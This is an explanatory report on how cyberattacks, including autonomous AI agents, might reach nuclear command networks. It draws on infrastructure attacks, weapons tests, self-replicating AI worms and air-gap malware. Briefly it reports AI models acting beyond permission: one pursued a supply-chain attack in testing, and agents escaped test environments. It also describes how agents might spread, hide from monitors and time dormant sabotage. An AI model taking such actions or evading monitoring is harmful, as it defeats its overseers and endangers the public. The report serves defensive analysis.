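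The group has caused no known physical damage, so its purpose is an inference. Many victims had little worth spying on, and the hackers were interested in reaching industrial controls, so the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. China denies involvement, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that American officials at a private meeting had taken a Chinese counterpart's remarks as an indirect admission of involvement, linked to US support for Taiwan.

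A second long campaign came to light in August 2026. Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, reports from court records that hackers had used compromised internet-connected devices for years against power companies and federal agencies, including the Department of Energy. The department is responsible for producing American nuclear warheads and for civilian energy research, so its being among the victims doesn't establish which kind of network was involved.

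These campaigns matter to nuclear command in two ways. Military bases buy much of their electricity and communications from civilian companies, so an attacker could interfere with a base without entering any military network. And if intruders can stay in ordinary companies' networks for five years, defenders of a military network can't treat a year without signs of intrusion as proof that nobody is there.

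### Poland, December 2025

On the morning of December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to destroy equipment across Poland's energy system. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two plants that produce heat and electricity. The larger plant serves nearly half a million customers, and the smaller one heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

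Nobody lost heat or power. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers destroyed the controllers that connect each site to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska thinks the attackers could have interrupted generation too, but calculates that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilized the grid.

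The attackers got in easily because the farms' remote-access equipment was exposed to the internet and required only a password. Many devices inside still had their factory-default passwords. Much of the destruction was automated, but the automation was rigid. When an attempt on one device failed, the attack did not continue to the other devices in that part of the network.

CERT Polska found much earlier signs of intrusion at the larger heating plant, starting in March 2025. They included a search for industrial control systems and the theft of the plant's password database, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible throughout. In December the attackers tried to erase data across the plant's computers, but security software recognized the malware and blocked it.

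The attack on the smaller plant is more instructive, and investigators took over three months to understand it. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route to the plant from a wind farm. Both sites had equipment on a private mobile network, run by the grid operator and separate from the public internet. The operator's settings allowed any device on that network to contact any other, which let the attackers reach the plant after getting onto the network through the wind farm.

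The attackers spent about a week studying the plant. On December 29 they stopped its steam turbine and water treatment system. Staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, and restored the controllers from backups quickly enough that customers noticed nothing. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day. By then the attackers had wiped or damaged the devices they had used to get in, and the repairs had erased more of the evidence.

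CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds that other countries widely use the same kind of private network, configured in the same way. To the grid operator's customers, the network was an outside one whose settings they could neither see nor change, though they had presumably thought of it as a protected link.

It remains unclear which Russian group carried out the attack, if the attackers were Russian. CERT Polska blames a group with links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two security companies, ESET and Dragos, attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group. Specialists with access to the wrecked equipment still disagreed about the culprit weeks later, so a government in a crisis may have to act without knowing who attacked it.

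### Many small targets in 2026

The attacks on American water utilities in summer 2026 involved more targets than any of the earlier cases but did less damage than some. Vicens (2026) reports in *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'* that hackers attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, counted malicious activity against more than 100 internet-connected water systems nationwide in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*.

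The attacks on water utilities used basic methods. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes attackers who found controllers on the open internet and locked out the owners by changing the controllers' addresses and passwords. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding, but CISA says none of the attacks caused significant disruption. This may be because the effects were local and utilities that could switch to manual operation suffered less. The FBI also noticed that several victims had similar setups provided by outside companies, so a method that worked on one customer could work on the next.

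Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, writes that investigators suspect groups linked to Iran. Such groups are also suspected of taking a British power plant offline for four days in July, though the evidence there is thinner. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, attributes the claim of an Iranian link to unnamed sources of The Telegraph, while the responsible minister confirmed only a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator".

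American agencies warned in August 2026 of another campaign against industrial controllers, in which the attackers use AI to write their tools (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). This AI-assisted programming involves far less autonomy than an agent running the attack.

### What testers did to American weapons

The best public evidence suggests that, for a long time, much military equipment was no harder to break into than a water utility. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed tests that the Department of Defense ran on its own weapons between 2012 and 2017. The testers routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems then under development.

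In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time. One team made users' screens display an instruction to insert two quarters to continue.

The operators' reactions are at least as worrying as the break-ins. In one case, testers went unnoticed in a system for weeks, even though they deliberately made their activity easy to detect. In another, testers repeatedly crashed a system, but the operators didn't suspect an attack because it often crashed anyway. Known flaws weren't always fixed either, and one program had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

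Some program officials dismissed the results as unrealistic, and they were partly right, because some testers started with access or information that an outsider would have to steal. Other limits made the tests milder than a real attack could be. The testers had days or weeks, while a hostile state has years, and they avoided some attacks for fear of breaking the equipment. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) notes that the department had not tested every system, so GAO expected the known flaws to be a small part of the total.

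GAO kept the names of the weapons secret, so the public can't tell whether any carried nuclear orders. The tests are also old. In a March 2021 follow-up, GAO found that the department was testing more and had hired more specialists, but that three of the five weapons contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when awarded. Because weapons stay in service for decades, some of the old flaws probably remain, though passwords as weak as the nine-second one are probably no longer typical.

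The 2022 hack of Viasat, an American satellite company, gives a rough idea of what happens when military communications fail in wartime. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on February 24, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the company's commercial network, which Ukrainian forces used. A senior Ukrainian official first called the attack a huge loss of communications, but later said the military had mainly used other channels and kept the satellite link as a backup. The attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

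### Breaking is easier than controlling

Except at Natanz, most of the attackers got in by ordinary means: an email attachment, a reused password, or a controller connected to the internet. An AI agent could clearly use these methods, and the tests on simulated company networks suggest that the best agents already can.

The slow part of these attacks was making equipment do a particular thing. Stuxnet's developers had inside knowledge and copies of the machines they were targeting. Triton's developers had about three years and still shut down the plant by accident. The attackers in Poland only wanted to break things, and needed just a few weeks of access to the systems around the small heating plant. An intruder who reaches a command network is therefore much more likely to disable something in it than to make it do what he wants.

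An agent could narrow that gap somewhat, because it would avoid some of the failures. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers could not reach some motor controls because they tried the wrong network port, and at the wind farms their automated attack stopped after a failed attempt. An agent could read the error and try something else. But trial and error is risky in a physical plant, where each failed attempt on a safety controller may stop the process and bring in investigators, as happened with Triton. An agent could learn how the computers work by experimenting on them, but might still have no safe way to learn how the machinery behind them works. This argument rests on a handful of cases, and it would be weaker if the attacker had a good simulation of the target.

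Staff repeatedly mistook sabotage for an ordinary breakdown, at the Saudi plant in June 2017, at the Polish heating plant and in the American weapons tests. People can also mistake ordinary breakdowns for an attack. In November 2026, the United States had more than a week of outages affecting Microsoft, banks, air traffic and internal systems at the National Security Agency. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports widespread fear of an attack, although officials had found no evidence that the failures were coordinated or malicious. They traced the halt in air traffic to problems during an upgrade of old equipment.

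### What carries over to nuclear command

Much of the equipment in nuclear command networks is old, rare or unique. An attacker can't download the manual for a missile field's communications system, or buy the system to practice on, as Triton's developers probably did with a safety controller. This is a serious obstacle to controlling the equipment and a smaller one to disrupting it. The obstacle is shrinking in the United States, because newer equipment built for internet-like networks will probably contain more commercial parts that an attacker can study.

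Nuclear command staff also have security clearances, and their superiors watch them more closely than a small utility watches its contractors. Clearance makes a bribed or disloyal insider less likely, but it doesn't help an honest operator recognize an intrusion, and the operators in GAO's tests also worked for the military.

Constant exercises are probably the better protection. Ukraine's crews restored power quickly because they still knew how to work the substations by hand, and its army had other ways to communicate when the satellite modems failed. Nuclear forces practice for the loss of command posts and radio links, so an intruder who disabled one channel would cause a kind of failure they already train for.

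The difference in available time greatly weakens the comparison, though. The Ukrainian crews had up to six hours, the Polish investigators had three months, and neither group made a decision that it couldn't later reverse. An American president facing a reported missile attack might have less than ten minutes. A failure that a utility could manage as a brief disruption could, in a nuclear crisis, last longer than the time available to make a decision.

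Shutting down also cannot protect a nuclear command network the way it protected the Saudi plant. A safety controller can stop a plant when it detects a disagreement, because the plant is safe when stopped. If a nuclear command network shut down whenever its computers disagreed, an enemy could disable it by causing disagreements, so its operators have to keep working with equipment they may have reason to distrust.

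Secrecy hinders attackers, who need to know what they are attacking, but it also keeps independent researchers from finding and reporting flaws. It also limits the public evidence of attacks. Poland published what happened to its heating plants, including photographs of the damaged controllers, but a government that found an intruder in its nuclear command network would have strong reasons to keep it secret. The lack of a public case is therefore only weak evidence that there has never been one.

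## How might agentic malware work unseen inside a military network?

To do harm inside a military network, an intruder has to find a way in, learn the network's layout, spread to the machines that matter, stay hidden, and then alter data or the behavior of equipment. AI agents have done parts of this in tests, mostly on imitation company networks. Nobody has publicly shown an agent completing every step on a military network, so any account of such an intrusion relies partly on inference.

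At least one military wants agents of this kind. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document that US Army Cyber Command, which handles the Army's hacking and network defense, circulated to potential contractors. Under a program called ECHOTRIBBLE, the command wants agents that find their own way through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets there. The program is at an early stage, and the document shows only what the Army hopes to get.

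### What an attacker gains from autonomy

The main advantage of agentic malware is that it doesn't need a link to an operator. When people run an intrusion, they have to send instructions into the network and get results out, and defenders can look for this traffic and cut it off. Stuxnet worked without such a link, but only because its developers had made every decision in advance. An agent that carried its own model could make decisions as it went.

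An agent can also adapt to machines its developers knew nothing about. This would be useful in a nuclear command network, where equipment from the 1970s works alongside equipment from the 2010s.

Finally, autonomous malware can attack many machines at once, while a human team can attend to only a few. Copies of the worm built by Guan and colleagues divided the targets among themselves and passed on any passwords they found. The worm has no central point, so removing some copies would not stop the others, which could attack a cleaned machine again. The attempts are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attack on a simulated company network cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, those prices are for using outside servers, and malware in a closed network would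 have to find its own computing power.

### Finding a way in

Human teams usually get in through a careless person, a supplier or a neglected device, and may need months to find one. An agent could examine many contractors, bases and suppliers at once. Prompt patching would not always keep it out. Google Cloud, whose subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins, reports that in 2025 attackers first exploited new vulnerabilities, on average, about seven days before a patch was available.

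If the network has no internet connection, the malware has to arrive with something that staff carry in or install. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, give the example of a nuclear-powered submarine, which is isolated at sea but could be vulnerable when it docks for maintenance. Malware could also arrive through a software supplier. In a testing incident reported by AISI (2026), the AI model Mythos 5 pursued an attack through the software supply chain without permission. The best protection at this stage is to have few entry points and to check everything that passes through them.

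### Learning the network

Human intruders have a lot to read once they are inside a network, including manuals, emails and settings. Those who caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine had spent at least six months in the power companies' networks. An agent could get through the same material much faster. Reiner says AI tools already let attackers process more data without human help and choose their targets better.

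An agent can use manuals and diagrams for nuclear systems only if they are on the network it has infected, and defenders can keep them off any network whose users don't need them. An agent could still observe which machines communicate and guess what each one does, but its guesses would probably be poor for equipment it had never read about.

### Spreading

Agents have made the clearest progress at moving from one machine to another. The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. Only commercial models could take over the network until July 2026, when Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government study, found that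 the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Internal barriers, which the worm did not face, would slow an agent down. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small parts and checking a user's identity at every request, so that one stolen password gives an attacker less access.

### Staying hidden

Human spies stay hidden largely by doing very little. An agent could also wait, and without an operator it would produce less traffic in and out of the network. But it learns by trial and error, which leaves records. Guan and colleagues' worm left traces that monitoring could recognize, though they had not tried to hide it. They warn that a future attacker could use the same reasoning to avoid detection.

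No public test has shown whether an agent could stay hidden for long. The worm ran for seven days at a time, and the fastest attack on AISI's hardest network took about five hours. An agent spying on a military network might have to go unnoticed for months by defenders who know what normal activity looks like.

### Altering data or behavior

Changing a maintenance record or a warning message without anyone objecting takes much more understanding than deleting a file. An agent might learn the usual format from examples on the network and write something plausible, but the false entry would also have to agree with backup copies, other sensors and what staff hear from colleagues by phone. The main defenses are therefore separate sources of information, along with physical switches that software cannot move. The idea that an agent could get past these defenses in a nuclear command network is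 conjecture.

### What holds an agent back

Self-sufficient malware has to run its model inside the target network, and the best open-weight models are very large. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 chips like the one the worm's model needs.

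Smaller models fit on one chip but fail more often. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a 27-billion-parameter model on a single chip broke into a simple target and copied itself there in 33 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, succeeded in 81 percent of attempts when it had an open-weight model to copy. Old command equipment is unlikely to have even one suitable chip. This could change as militaries install their own AI systems, because a server that can run a defensive agent can also run a hostile one. The owners might still notice if their chips were busy with unauthorized work for days.

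Agents also make mistakes about what they have found. When the worm missed a machine's real flaw, it had most often invented another or focused on a harmless program. When it found the right flaw but failed to exploit it, malformed code was the cause in 66 percent of cases. In another 25 percent, it identified the kind of flaw but could not locate it. Guan and colleagues could check every machine directly. An attacker with no link to the malware could not, and might believe that a backup system was disabled when it was still working. Operating without a link makes the malware harder to detect, but it also prevents the attacker from correcting the malware's mistakes.

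Success rates in tests don't reflect the consequences of failure. An agent that completes a simulated attack in three of ten attempts gets a fresh network after each failure, whereas a failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders. Stuxnet's developers reduced this risk by rehearsing on similar centrifuges. An attacker who can't obtain a copy of a nuclear communications system has to make the first attempt on the real one.

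AI systems are quickly becoming more reliable at cyberattacks, at least on ordinary networks. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) concluded that leading systems were not yet reliable at complete attacks. That conclusion already looks out of date for undefended company networks, since GPT-6.2 Astra has solved AISI's hardest one. However, nobody can download that model and put it in a worm.

### Does skill with common software carry over to secret code?

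Claude Mythos Preview made this question more pressing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model could discover and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, work that would take professionals days. It succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Some people conclude that it would do as well against the software in a missile warning system.

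Some of the worm's skill would probably carry over to military systems. Programmers everywhere make similar mistakes, and an agent doesn't need a published description of each one. The worm recognized general weaknesses, such as careless settings, in 82.6 percent of cases and published flaws in 80.3 percent. Some military systems also contain commercial software, and fewer outsiders have looked for errors in the secret parts. Defense Department testers, whose results GAO reviewed, found many simple flaws in weapons under development.

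But the tests give agents help that a real attacker would lack, such as the source code in ExploitGym. Agents also do better against familiar systems. The worm exploited 63 to 72 percent of targets in its two best categories, which mostly involve Linux and well-known services, but only 34 to 49 percent in the categories covering websites, Windows and attacks that depend on stolen passwords. Guan and colleagues attribute the trouble with Windows partly to training data, which mostly describes managing it through menus rather than typed commands. Windows is still far better documented than any military terminal, so the worm would presumably do worse against one. The worm also consulted a library of known vulnerabilities, and no public library covers secret equipment.

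Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network, provides a little evidence about whether AI models can operate specialized equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck among the network's ordinary computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. The later version completed the simulation, which suggests some ability with specialized equipment, though the network had no defenders.

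Open-weight models are much further behind at exploiting flaws than at moving through weak networks. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and it gained full control with none of them. The best American models averaged 20. Since Kimi K3 failed even on Chrome, which is among the most closely studied programs in the world, an agent built on it would be a poor choice for exploiting flaws in secret code on its own.

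A model's ability to reason about code probably carries over to unfamiliar systems, but knowledge of a particular system does not, so much depends on whether an attacker can steal the code. The attacker could then have a stronger model study the stolen copy on outside computers, leaving no trace on the target, and use the results to write ordinary malware. AI may therefore be more useful before an intrusion than during it, and a contractor's copy of the code needs protection almost as much as the system itself. Even a complete copy would not show how crews use the equipment or what they would find suspicious.

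### Why nobody might notice

Intruders often go unnoticed for weeks or months. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders in its 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11. It attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans working in foreign companies' IT departments. The median for these cases was 122 days, according to The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks*. Google Cloud reports that some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, while organizations commonly keep activity records for 90. The evidence of how such an intruder got in may be gone by the time anyone investigates. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found.

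Many victims learn of an intrusion from someone else. According to a longform.social summary of Mandiant's findings, 52 percent of organizations detected the intrusion themselves and outsiders notified 34 percent. The owners of a classified network would probably get less of this help, because few outsiders can see its traffic. They may compensate with closer monitoring, but there is no public data on how well that works.

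Real alarms can also get lost among false ones. Suppose monitoring software examines a million events a day, of which ten are hostile. It catches all ten but also flags one harmless event in a thousand. Staff would receive about 1,010 alarms a day, and 99 percent would be false. Old equipment makes this worse because it breaks down often, and staff who have restarted the same machine many times have little reason to suspect an attack when it fails again.

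Operators also have to trust their displays to some extent, because they have no other view of a satellite or a distant radar. The engineers at Natanz trusted old readings that Stuxnet had recorded and was replaying. Staff who check American missile warnings also speak to the sensor sites, which is a real safeguard, but it would fail if the people there were reading the same corrupted data.

Johnson and Krabill argue that AI-enhanced attacks on nuclear systems would be "almost impossible to detect and authenticate" in the time available. They note that NORAD staff have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of a missile attack. That is too little time to investigate a computer. But an intruder would probably have been in the network for weeks or months by then, and defenders could have found the malware at any point. Their argument is much stronger for malware that escapes notice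 until a crisis than for intrusions in general.

### What defenders can detect

A single action by an agent may look harmless. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues that defenders have to look at how actions fit together over time and across systems. For example, an account might read a manual, then contact a machine it has never used, then try several passwords. That sequence is more suspicious than any of the actions alone.

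Another option is to set up decoys. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes fake systems that attract autonomous attackers and reveal how they work. Legitimate users have no reason to visit a decoy, so an alarm from one is much more likely to be real. An agent that explores widely may be especially likely to find one.

AI can also do the monitoring. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, set AI attackers against simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The attackers achieved between 41 and 100 percent of their goals without a defender, depending on the network, and between 0 and 55 percent with one. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a company exercise, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the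 number of captured machines by 45 percent.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions favored the defenders. In some tests the defender had full control of every machine from the start, and many lasted only an hour, which is too short to show whether it would catch a patient intruder. The lead researchers also work for a security company. In one failure particularly relevant to nuclear command, a smaller defensive model in the company exercise detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but then failed to replace passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

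A nuclear command network has to keep working during an attack, so a defensive agent that cuts off a healthy machine could help the attacker. The US Army seems aware of this problem. *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the Army's Project Griffin calls for agents that can tell real threats from false alarms and act on them without waiting for a human. The Army also wants a record of every action, an undo function and a master switch to turn the agents off. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" a whole network protection team of agents. These plans are for Army networks in general, and it isn't publicly known whether they will extend to nuclear command.

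Reiner thinks AI is currently helping defenders more than attackers, except in deception such as phishing and deepfakes, but expects that advantage to disappear fairly soon. There is little independent evidence to settle the matter. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, call for tests against active defenders, but note that these are expensive and depend on the defenders' skill. AISI said in April 2026 that it would run such tests. Its blog had listed no results by late October, and the hard network it reported on in December had no security team monitoring it.

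### Which stages are real so far?

The evidence is strongest for learning and spreading through ordinary networks, and weakest for hiding and for controlled changes to specialized equipment.

| Stage | Demonstrated | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | People using AI tools have broken into real organizations, reportedly including unclassified US government systems | An agent getting into a classified network on its own |
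| Learning the network | Agents have found their way around simulated company networks within hours | An agent working out a military system with few or no documents |
| Spreading | A worm copied itself to about 62 percent of a vulnerable test network | A worm spreading through a divided, closely watched military network |
| Staying hidden | Human spies have kept access to real networks for years | An agent remaining hidden for months without an operator |
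| Altering data or behavior | Human-built malware has sabotaged real equipment, and an AI agent has completed an attack on a simulated industrial network | An agent making deliberate, unnoticed changes to nuclear command equipment |

A complete intrusion is less likely to succeed than any single stage. An agent with an even chance at each of the five stages, for example, would get through all of them about 3 percent of the time. An attacker can improve those odds by trying many ways in, since failures outside the network set the attacker back little, although failures inside are more likely to expose the malware. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption also has better odds, because crude damage requires less knowledge of the equipment and the malware doesn't need to stay hidden afterward.

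## Does an air gap keep malware out of nuclear systems?

An air gap means that a system has no network connection to less trusted networks. It keeps out attackers who need a live connection, but not malware that arrives on a USB drive or inside a new part. Nuclear command systems constantly take in data, software and equipment from outside.

### What an air gap prevents

Nobody on the internet can search an air-gapped computer for weaknesses, try stolen passwords on it or send it commands. The attackers who struck Ukraine in 2015 operated circuit breakers remotely, and the hackers who hit American water utilities in 2026 found controllers on the open internet. Neither method works across an air gap. If malware gets in some other way, it can't easily send back what it finds or receive new instructions.

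People also use "air gap" for weaker arrangements. Some supposedly separate networks connect to others through a firewall, which filters traffic but lets some through. Others have a one-way link, a device that physically limits data to one direction. A one-way link into a network stops stolen files from leaving by that route, but a harmful file could still come in. Classified networks don't necessarily have an air gap either. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, wrote that the US military's secret and top secret networks had "only the thinnest of connections" to the public internet, which is still much safer than an ordinary connection.

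Data has to cross an air gap because nuclear forces can't work without it. Planners need current intelligence about targets, and submarines need to know their exact positions. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018) lists weather reports, satellite positioning and targeting information among the data that an attacker might tamper with. Computers also need software updates, and old equipment needs repairs and spare parts. A courier can carry an update on a disk, but staff have only a few minutes to assess a missile warning, so a warning center needs a permanent link to its satellites and radars.

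### Five ways across

Removable media, such as USB drives and disks, are the most familiar way for malware to cross an air gap. If someone copies a file from an infected office computer to a drive and plugs the drive into an isolated machine, the malware can travel with it. This old method still works on ordinary computers. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) describes a USB worm that is spreading again, seven years after police seized the servers behind it.

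The supply chain is harder to watch, because a supplier can deliver malware without knowing it. Unal and Lewis explain that a compromised computer chip may appear to work normally while it leaks or corrupts data, and that most countries buy their chips on the world market. Suppliers are also easier to break into than the systems they supply. In 2010, hackers repeatedly breached General Dynamics, which builds American missile submarines, and Northrop Grumman, which is building the next American land-based missile.

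The United States may itself have used the supply chain to sabotage North Korean missiles. According to Unal and Lewis, the George W. Bush administration investigated the missiles' supply chain, and analysts who examined debris from a 2012 North Korean rocket found parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea. American hackers later reportedly got into parts of the missile program and made some tests fail. New missiles often fail, so the failures alone are weak evidence of sabotage.

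Technicians bring in maintenance equipment that may recently have been connected to other networks. Unal and Lewis give the example of digital tools for fixing or testing backup generators on a submarine in dock. The generators don't handle launch orders, so the people who protect those orders might pay them little attention.

An insider working for a foreign government can deliberately carry malware across an air gap. More often, presumably, a loyal employee brings it in by accident on an infected drive.

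Finally, some connections are forgotten or unknown, such as a line that a contractor installed for remote repairs and never removed. A system is air-gapped only if no cable or radio links it to an outside network, so a single overlooked link means there is no gap. Computer security specialists make such mistakes too. In 2026, AI agents reached real organizations from test environments that were less isolated than the testers had intended.

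### Agent.btz

In 2008, a worm called Agent.btz got into the US military's classified networks. Someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one, according to *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, a Pentagon news report on remarks by William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense. Until then, Lynn said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated." *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that Lynn considered it the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time.

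Shachtman describes the worm as a variant of a three-year-old program that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. The military still needed nearly 14 months to remove it, and banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010.

Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency but declined to give evidence. Officers who worked on the cleanup told Shachtman that they never established who was responsible or whether any information got out. Nobody disputes that the worm got past the separation and reached classified computers. But it needed an outside connection to send anything back, and those networks had almost none, so the separation may still have prevented secrets from leaking, and the worm's makers may never have learned where it had spread.

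During the cleanup, General Kevin Chilton asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer for over a month. He was then the head of STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear forces. Commanders can't be sure that a network is isolated if they don't know what is on it. The military has since installed monitoring software on its computers, made updates mandatory and created Cyber Command, so 2008 is a poor guide to conditions now. There is no public report that Agent.btz reached nuclear command systems.

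### Seventeen tools for isolated networks

The best survey of real attacks on isolated networks is *Jumping the Air Gap*, by the Slovak security company ESET (2021). It compares all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to cross air gaps. Every one used USB drives to carry data across, attacked Windows computers and spied on its victims. This includes Stuxnet, which gathered information as well as wrecking centrifuges. All 17 came from well-resourced hacking groups of the kind that usually work for governments.

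Most of the tools start on a computer with an internet connection. When someone plugs in a drive, the malware hides on it and infects an isolated machine once the drive is connected there. When the drive returns to the first computer, it carries stolen files. In rarer cases, no connected computer was involved, and all the evidence pointed to a person on site who prepared the drive and collected the results.

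About half of the tools could carry information only outward. Their operators could not send new commands, so the malware could perform only the tasks built into it. Most of the others accepted just a few simple commands, such as stealing files of a certain kind.

The survey covers only malware that somebody found, and malware is hard to find on isolated networks. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send back over the internet, and isolated computers send none. The oldest tool dates from 2005 but became public only in 2014, according to SecurityWeek. ESET knows three of the 17 tools only from leaked documents.

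ESET's definition of an air-gap tool also covers only malware that has a covert way to communicate with the attacker across the gap. It excludes malware that arrives in a spare part and does its damage without reporting to anyone, and it would exclude an agent that needed no contact with its operator. The finding that every tool used USB drives is therefore strong evidence about spying on isolated Windows computers, but little evidence about sabotage through suppliers.

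### Newer cases

Attackers have kept using USB drives since 2021. ESET later found that the group GoldenJackal had attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and then a government organization in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. The group built two separate sets of tools in five years, which ESET considers unusual because each takes so much work. ESET could not tell how the attackers first got in, never found some of the components, and could not connect the group to a particular government.

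The attackers communicated with the embassy malware slowly, using drives that travelled to and from the isolated computer. One drive brought back a description of the computer, the attackers chose programs to suit it, and the next drive delivered them.

*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. The malware used removable drives to carry commands in and information out, and could record keystrokes, sound and video. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports that five of the campaign's six tools were new to researchers. The bait was a North Korean newspaper article in Arabic, so the target was probably someone interested in North Korea's view of the world. The campaign is good evidence that attackers still use this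 method, but it doesn't show that the method works against a military command center where guards and software check every drive.

Researchers have also moved data off isolated computers using sound, light and radio. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the most recent method, which uses changes in USB power. But these methods work only on a computer that is already infected, and ESET's survey found no confirmed real attack that used one, so ordinary removable drives deserve more attention from defenders.

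### What changes when the malware can reason

Until now, malware on an air-gapped network has either been limited to what its developers planned or had to wait for someone to carry in new commands on a drive. If a technician took a drive in and out once a week, an operator who needed 20 rounds of questions and answers to understand the network would wait 20 weeks. Guan and colleagues' worm sent hundreds of queries to its model for each machine it attacked, and 200 weekly exchanges would take almost four years. A skilled person would need fewer exchanges, but an agent running its own model inside the network would not have to wait for any of them.

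An agent could also help time the malware's activation. A state that hid malware in an enemy's command network would probably want it to stay dormant until a war, but an air gap makes it hard to send a signal to activate it, and a preset date works only if the state knows when the war will start. An agent could in principle infer from network traffic that a crisis had begun. No one has publicly tested this, and the agent could mistake an exercise for a crisis and start the damage then.

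The agent would have to bring a model or find one. A small one is easy to bring. The 27-billion-parameter model from the self-copying tests takes up about 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, and would fit on a cheap thumb drive. Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would need a large portable disk and almost four hours of copying at 100 megabytes a second, which somebody might well notice.

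Running the model is the bigger problem, because the older equipment in NC3 is unlikely to have a suitable chip. An ordinary processor can run a small model, but far more slowly, so the agent would probably have to install itself on a newer machine nearby and work from there.

The malware might instead use a model that the owners had installed. It would then need to bring only a small program that sends queries to that model. Shanahan expects that militaries will probably put AI into NC3 systems as well as conventional ones over the next decade, which would make this approach more plausible. The owners could limit who may query the model and log every query, and the model might refuse to help.

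An agent behind an air gap also can't look up information online. Guan and colleagues' worm relied on public advisories to exploit the newest flaws. In an isolated network, it would have only the documents it carried and those it found there. Its makers would have to guess which documents to include.

Slow updates partly offset the protection an air gap provides. Someone has to carry in and test every update to an isolated computer, so owners tend to fall behind, and a flaw fixed elsewhere years ago may still be open. The malware's AI model may well have learned about that flaw in training. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, warns that an air gap doesn't stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits."

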